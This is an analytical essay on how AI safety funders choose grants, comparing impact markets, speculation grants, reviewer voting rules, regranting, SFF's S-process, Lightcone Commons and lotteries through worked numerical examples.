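Investors in an impact market, like venture capitalists, don't have to pay for any harm their projects do. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that this makes some harmful projects profitable. Suppose a $50,000 project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 of harm. On average, it does $350,000 more harm than good. But its certificates have a 10% chance of selling for $1 million, so an investor would get back $100,000 on average, twice the project's cost.

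A commenter on the proposal from Impact Markets explained why critics wouldn't drive the price down by short selling, which means betting that it will fall. The certificates are worth $100,000 on average to whoever holds them, because a harmful result can only reduce their value to zero. Anyone who sells them short at $60,000 therefore expects to lose $40,000.

The team proposed paying only for projects that looked beneficial *before* they started. A funder who followed that rule would refuse to buy the certificates even if the gamble succeeded. However, investors need only one rich buyer who ignores the rule. The team replied that anyone with money and a large following can already offer rewards for dangerous work, and that prize contests don't routinely cause catastrophes. It could also remove certificates or shut down its own marketplace. This is a reasonable defence of a small experiment,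 but less reassuring about the much larger market the team hoped to see.

Another suggestion was to make founders put up collateral that they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, about $56,000 would be enough to make the gamble unprofitable. But nobody knows the odds in advance, and a standard deposit of that size would shut out founders with harmless projects but no savings.

Insurance would let founders cover losses larger than they could pay themselves. An insurer who understood the project would charge at least $450,000, and that price would stop the project. Founders would have to buy the policy before they began, because anyone who waited until the project had succeeded would pay almost nothing. Few people starting a project today expect to sell certificates later, so few would buy a policy. And no insurer could pay for the kind of catastrophe that AI safety funders worry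 about most.

Speculation grants have a milder version of the same problem. A commenter on an SFF forum announcement pointed out that a grant's assessed value apparently can't fall below zero. Suppose Tallinn sets aside $2 million to refill budgets, and a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of making every other grant look almost worthless by comparison. In that case the speculator would receive nearly the whole $2 million, so making the grant adds about $200,000 to their budget on average, however much harm it does the other 90% of the time.

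Speculators don't keep this money for themselves. SFF chooses them, expects them to tell each other about their grants, and can change the rules. It could also subtract from a speculator's budget when a grant turns out to be harmful, but the speculator could lose at most the whole budget, which averages about $500,000.

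## Grants decided by one person, a committee, pooled evaluators or a lottery

An SFF speculator can approve a grant alone, while most funders want several people to agree. Suppose three reviewers read every proposal in the example pool, and each independently approves 60% of the hits and 20% of the duds. The funder could pay for any proposal that at least one reviewer approves, or it could require two approvals or all three.

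| Rule | Hits approved | Duds approved | Grants | Net value, harmless duds | Net value, $200,000 harm per dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 20% | 44 | $25.6M | $18.0M |
| Any yes | 93.6% | 48.8% | 102 | $36.6M | $18.0M |
| Majority | 64.8% | 10.4% | 26 | $29.8M | $25.8M |
| Unanimity | 21.6% | 0.8% | 4 | $10.4M | $10.1M |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, so the differences are due only to how the funder counts their votes. Funding a project on any yes is best when duds are harmless, and requiring a majority is better once each dud does more than about $93,000 of harm. Requiring unanimity would beat requiring a majority only if each dud did more than $1 million of harm. Yet 59% of grants made under unanimity are hits, compared with 9% under any yes, so the success rate is again a misleading guide to which rule is best.

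If money is scarce, the funder should rank proposals by how many votes they got. With $4.5 million, a funder who starts with the proposals that got three votes and works down gets about 7.2 hits, compared with 4.1 for one who picks at random among all proposals with at least one vote.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Reviewers who trained in the same places and read the same papers won't make independent mistakes. Suppose all three reviewers would always reject the same quarter of the hits. Each approves 80% of the other hits, so each still approves 60% overall, and they judge duds independently as before. Funding on any yes now nets only $27.2 million, while funding on a majority nets $31.0 million. The main advantage of funding on any yes is that one reviewer can catch a hit the others miss, which can't happen with the quarter that all three reject.

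A funder who adds an unconventional reviewer to a committee but keeps majority voting may get little from it. Suppose an outsider who approves 60% of every kind of hit and 20% of duds replaces one of the three reviewers. If one yes is enough to fund a project, the net gain rises to $34.2 million. If a majority is required, it falls to $28.6 million, because the other two reviewers never approve the unusual projects and the outsider is worse than the replaced reviewer at spotting ordinary hits.

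Outsiders can't easily tell whether evaluators share a blind spot. Zvi Mowshowitz described serving as an evaluator in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, and noted in the discussion of that piece that most of the money in that round went to organisations that explicitly identified with effective altruism. That could mean the evaluators had similar tastes, or that those organisations were the best applicants.

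Public reviews can also spread one person's mistake to other funders. *Open Thread 441* on Astral Codex Ten describes grantmaking.ai as a site where anyone can share evaluations of AI safety projects. An early review that is wrongly negative could discourage every funder who reads it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Funders who don't coordinate are in effect using the any-yes rule, since a project needs only one of them to say yes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is dangerous when a project can do harm. If several well-meaning people can each act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. The largest overestimate also tends to grow with the number of people.

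Suppose a project would do $1 million more harm than good, and each funder's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 million. Even if no funder is reckless or badly informed, a single funder has a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one thinks so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several solutions. The funders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can lower its own estimate of the project's value, because its decision matters only if all the others have said no, which is evidence against the project. Or they can agree to follow the group's judgement, for example by voting, even when one of them disagrees.

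If the five funders mark down their estimates by each acting only when their own estimate is above about $800,000, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls back to 16%. A project that would do $1 million of net good still has a 98% chance, compared with 84% when a single funder decides alone. Five independent opinions are therefore an advantage, provided that each funder raises their bar to allow for the other four. If the five share the same errors, a high bar mostly rejects good projects.

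Hits-based giving and the unilateralist's curse imply opposite decisions about a project that every other funder has turned down. Karnofsky's ideal hit is a project whose value few others see, but a harmful project looks much the same to a funder who overestimates it. The funder should therefore ask why the others said no. Going ahead can be reasonable if they thought the project would probably achieve nothing, but if they thought it was dangerous, the funder should assume that they may have seen a risk that the funder missed.

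A funder could also let any reviewer veto a project for risk of severe harm, while judging ordinary quality by a more generous rule. The harm check described earlier catches 80% of harmful projects and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. If three people do it independently and any of them can veto, they stop 99% of the harmful projects but also 27% of the safe ones. If a veto requires two of the three, they stop 90% of the harmful projects and 3% of the safe ones. The single veto is reasonable for the few projects that could do severe damage, but it blocks far too many safe projects to be used for everything else.

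### One person with discretion

The best evidence on letting one person overrule a panel comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts score the proposals, but a programme director can recommend a low-scoring proposal over a high-scoring one. Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* uses the agency's internal records to study how directors used this freedom.

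Directors often used their discretion to override reviewers' scores, and many of the projects they chose would not have been funded under a strict ranking by average score. They tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially ones that at least one reviewer rated very highly. The projects they promoted over higher-scoring ones did about as well as the others on early measures such as publications and patents.

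This need not contradict Wang's study, in which conference papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery. Wang applied a mechanical rule to the scores, whereas an ARPA-E director could read the objections, talk to the applicants and decide whether the enthusiast was right. The NIH staff who funded a few grants with poor scores also did better than those scores predicted. Disagreement among reviewers may be a useful reason to look more closely at a proposal, even if it is a poor reason to fund it automatically.

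The ARPA-E results reflect directors' management as well as their selection, because directors manage projects closely after choosing them. Nobody knows how the proposals they passed over would have done. Early patents and papers are also weak evidence of whether a project became a hit, and finding hits is what a director with unusual tastes is supposed to be good at.

One person can also run out of time. Scott Alexander runs a grants programme through his blog with help from evaluators and other funders. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications. Alexander writes that he turned down some great ideas because nobody could examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. These rejections are probably false negatives that a second decision-maker with different expertise could reduce.

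### Regranting

Regranting gives many people that discretion. A donor gives each regrantor a budget to award on their own judgement, usually to people or projects they already know about.

A single regrantor could replace a panel if they know enough. In the example pool, giving each proposal to one regrantor who approved 80% of the hits and 15% of the duds would net about $36.4 million. That is almost as much as three ordinary reviewers would net if one yes were enough to fund a proposal, and it takes a third of the reading. Someone who has worked with an applicant might well be that accurate, but they might also be funding a friend.

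The largest trial was at the FTX Future Fund, which FTX's founder and his colleagues launched in February 2022. The fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, ran an open call, and had its own staff seek out grants. Its June 2022 update compared the three methods.

| Method | Grants and investments | Money | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | $377,000 |
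| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M |

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, so about 4% succeeded. The fund's staff were most enthusiastic about regranting, which had led them to people and projects they wouldn't otherwise have found. They were less happy with the open call, which had taken up much of their time. But these were first impressions of programmes the staff had designed themselves, formed after four months, when hardly any of the projects had finished, so the comparison is better evidence about staff time than about which method found the most hits.

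FTX's collapse that November cut the comparison short. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs. Others had received their money but didn't know if they could keep it, since a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover recent gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

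The Future Fund had spread its decisions across a hundred people, which protected grantees from one person's bad judgement but not from the failure of the single source of money for all the grants. A project that got half its budget from each of two unrelated donors would have been much safer, even if both donors had relied on the same committee.

Manifund has run a smaller regranting programme since 2023. Its staff check that each grant is legal and suitable for a charity. Regrantors explain their grants in public, so commenters can point out dangers the regrantor missed. This is a low-effort version of the discussion that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but it works only for projects that can safely be discussed in public.

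Manifund's best-known early grants include some of the first funding for Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop their abilities during training. Two years later, evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for the same group. This is a good sign because the evaluators had no stake in the original grant, but they were judging the group's promise as well as its results. Manifund doesn't seem to have published a count of how its regrants turned out, so Timaeus may be unusual.

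Regranting also depends on whom the regrantors know. The UK's Alignment Project drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and no small group of regrantors would have contacts in most of them. Regrantors can also consider applications from strangers, but then they have little advantage over ordinary reviewers.

### How the S-process pools evaluators

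The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates grants without votes, using a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator estimates how much each additional dollar to a project would be worth. According to SFF, an algorithm then cycles through the evaluators, giving the next portion of each one's money to the project where that evaluator values it most at that point.

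Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, can each direct $300,000, in steps of $100,000. The candidates are a theory project, a project to test AI models, and a training course. Ana and Ben give these values per dollar, which fall as a project receives more money from anyone:

| Money to the project | Ana: theory | Ana: testing | Ana: course | Ben: theory | Ben: testing | Ben: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
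| First $100,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Third $100,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to theory. Ben gives $100,000 to testing. Ana values a second $100,000 for theory at 6, so she pays for that, and Ben gives the course its first $100,000. A third $100,000 for theory is worth only 3 to Ana, while a second $100,000 for testing is worth 4, so she gives her last $100,000 to testing. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the course, so each project ends up with $200,000.

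If the funder had averaged the two sets of numbers, theory would have received nothing, because Ben's zero would have offset Ana's high number, and the other two projects would have received $300,000 each. Under the S-process, Ana can fund a project that Ben thinks is worthless, but only from her own share. For projects with one strong supporter, the S-process therefore works much like an "any yes" rule, except that it limits how much any one supporter can spend.

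When they take turns, it also doesn't matter that Ben uses bigger numbers. If Ana doubled all of hers, taking turns would give the same result, but averaging would now give theory at least $100,000.

Ana can still gain by lying. If she claims that testing is worthless to her, her last $100,000 goes to theory, and Ben spends his last $100,000 on testing because testing still has only $100,000. Theory then gets $300,000, testing $200,000 and the course $100,000, which Ana slightly prefers. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that evaluators can game the method to some extent, but says it would be obvious if they did. That is probably true among a dozen people who argue about their estimates for months, but it would be less reliable among strangers.

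In a real round, the evaluators don't have equal shares. Jaan Tallinn sets a similar falling curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that person direct more money, and he can adjust the final amounts. These choices can greatly affect how much each group directs. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had six evaluators on its main track and three on a track about protecting freedom. The fund expected the freedom evaluators to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $14 million, nearly as much as the main track's $15 million.

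In the same round, the fund also ran a simulated evaluator that used the average of all the evaluators' curves and directed $3.6 million. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the few freedom evaluators. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated evaluator. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the simulated evaluator had less reason to fund a group that others had already funded. But a fund that relied only on averages would probably have supported more groups like FAR AI and fewer groups that only a few evaluators strongly favored.

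### What evaluators think of it

In 2026, one of the main-track evaluators criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. He liked the basic idea of letting people with different views each fund the projects they think best, without giving anyone too much power. But he guessed that the grants achieved only somewhat more than half the value that a better system would get from the same budget. If the figure were 60%, fixing a $30 million round would be worth as much as adding $20 million to it.

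His most serious complaint was that evaluators' curves often didn't match their opinions. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after he objected. Someone who thought he might be that evaluator replied that the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism. The S-process treats these curves as exact, so an evaluator who sets every curve to reach zero too early will unintentionally spread money thinly over many projects.

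The critic also thought evaluators paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money and whether Good Ventures would have funded the applicant anyway. Many evaluators were new to grantmaking and lacked information that professional grantmakers had. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the time limits had already made "substantial reliance on heuristics" inevitable a year earlier, when there were fewer applications.

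The organisation that runs the process disputed some details. It said evaluators did divide the detailed work between them and had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. It also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so many applicants didn't have to wait five months for their first money. It argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications.

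Mowshowitz thought the criticisms were valid but rated the process positively overall. Most of the criticisms concern poor information and clumsy software. A committee with the same workload would have both problems, and it would also fail to fund projects that only one member supports.

### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons opens the S-process to many funders. Funders can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Habryka suggests about 10 hours of reading for a funder who doesn't yet know which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects directly.

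Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. The first funder could save its $75,000 by pretending not to be interested, but participants can normally see each other's priorities.

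Evaluators no longer have to attend meetings or look at every application, so a specialist can judge only the projects they understand. Projects don't need a speculation grant to qualify, and rounds should take place every three months. These changes address several of the complaints about SFF. Staff give each application star ratings before the evaluators read it, which may create a new problem. A commenter asked whether the ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. They easily could if busy evaluators skip one-star applications, and all the evaluators would then miss the same projects.

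Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. Someone who attracts $2 million from funders earns $40,000, whether or not the grants succeed. The fee is fair pay for a lot of work, but it rewards evaluators for being persuasive and for agreeing with rich donors. Paying part of it two years later, after a review of the grants, would reduce this problem.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant, which protects unusual projects but doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. Habryka relies on evaluators criticising each other's plans, and that may well be enough for most grants. But if funders disagree strongly about what is dangerous, one of them will eventually fund a project that most of the others think harmful.

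Habryka expected the first round to give away $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants. It also takes applications for other programmes, such as the Epistemics Fund, and automatically enters them in its own rounds, so an applicant reaches several funders with one form. It will take several years to see whether this process leads to better grants than SFF's.

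### Lotteries above a minimum standard

In the usual grant lottery, reviewers remove proposals that fall below a minimum standard, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, so ranking them mostly adds delay and bias. A lottery also gives unconventional ideas the same chance as fashionable ones, and applicants gain less from polishing a proposal that is already good enough.

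Suppose a funder with $4.5 million uses the looser bar from earlier, which leaves 104 proposals containing about nine hits. Funding 45 of them at random yields 3.9 hits on average, whereas funding the 45 with the highest scores yields 7. The gap is this large only because the example assumes fairly accurate reviewers. If reviewers could recognise bad proposals but could not rank the others, a lottery would yield as many hits on average as funding by score.

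A narrower lottery costs much less. The funder could pay for the top 30 proposals outright and draw the other 15 by lot from the next 30. With the same accurate reviewers, this yields about 6.8 hits, so the expected loss is about $800,000.

Several science funders have tried lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to award small grants for unusual ideas, drawing from proposals that reviewers judge sound and potentially transformative. In a survey of applicants, 63% of the 126 who replied approved of the lottery and 25% didn't, though winners liked it more than losers did. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose some projects and drew others at random from the shortlist. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't rank one proposal above another at the cutoff. The British Academy, which has drawn lots for small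 grants since 2022, reports a more diverse group of applicants and winners.

These trials show that lotteries are practical and that most applicants will accept them. They provide very little evidence on whether lotteries lead to better or worse research, because the grants are small and fairly recent.

No AI safety funder seems to have chosen proposals by lottery. Some donors in effective altruism have used a *donor* lottery, which picks the decision-maker at random. For example, if ten people put in $10,000 each, one of them wins the right to direct the whole $100,000. Everyone directs $10,000 on average, as they would have anyway, but only the winner has to spend weeks investigating, and the choice depends entirely on that person.

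A funder with plenty of money has little use for a lottery, because it can fund everything above its bar. Lotteries suit small funders with many similar applicants, such as people asking for a few months' salary to learn alignment research. Even then, a lottery that is easy to enter could attract weak applicants. If 300 more people applied to the first lottery with duds and half of them met the minimum standard, the same 45 grants would yield only 1.6 hits. The minimum standard also has to include the check for severe harm, since a random draw gives a dangerous project the same chance as a safe one.
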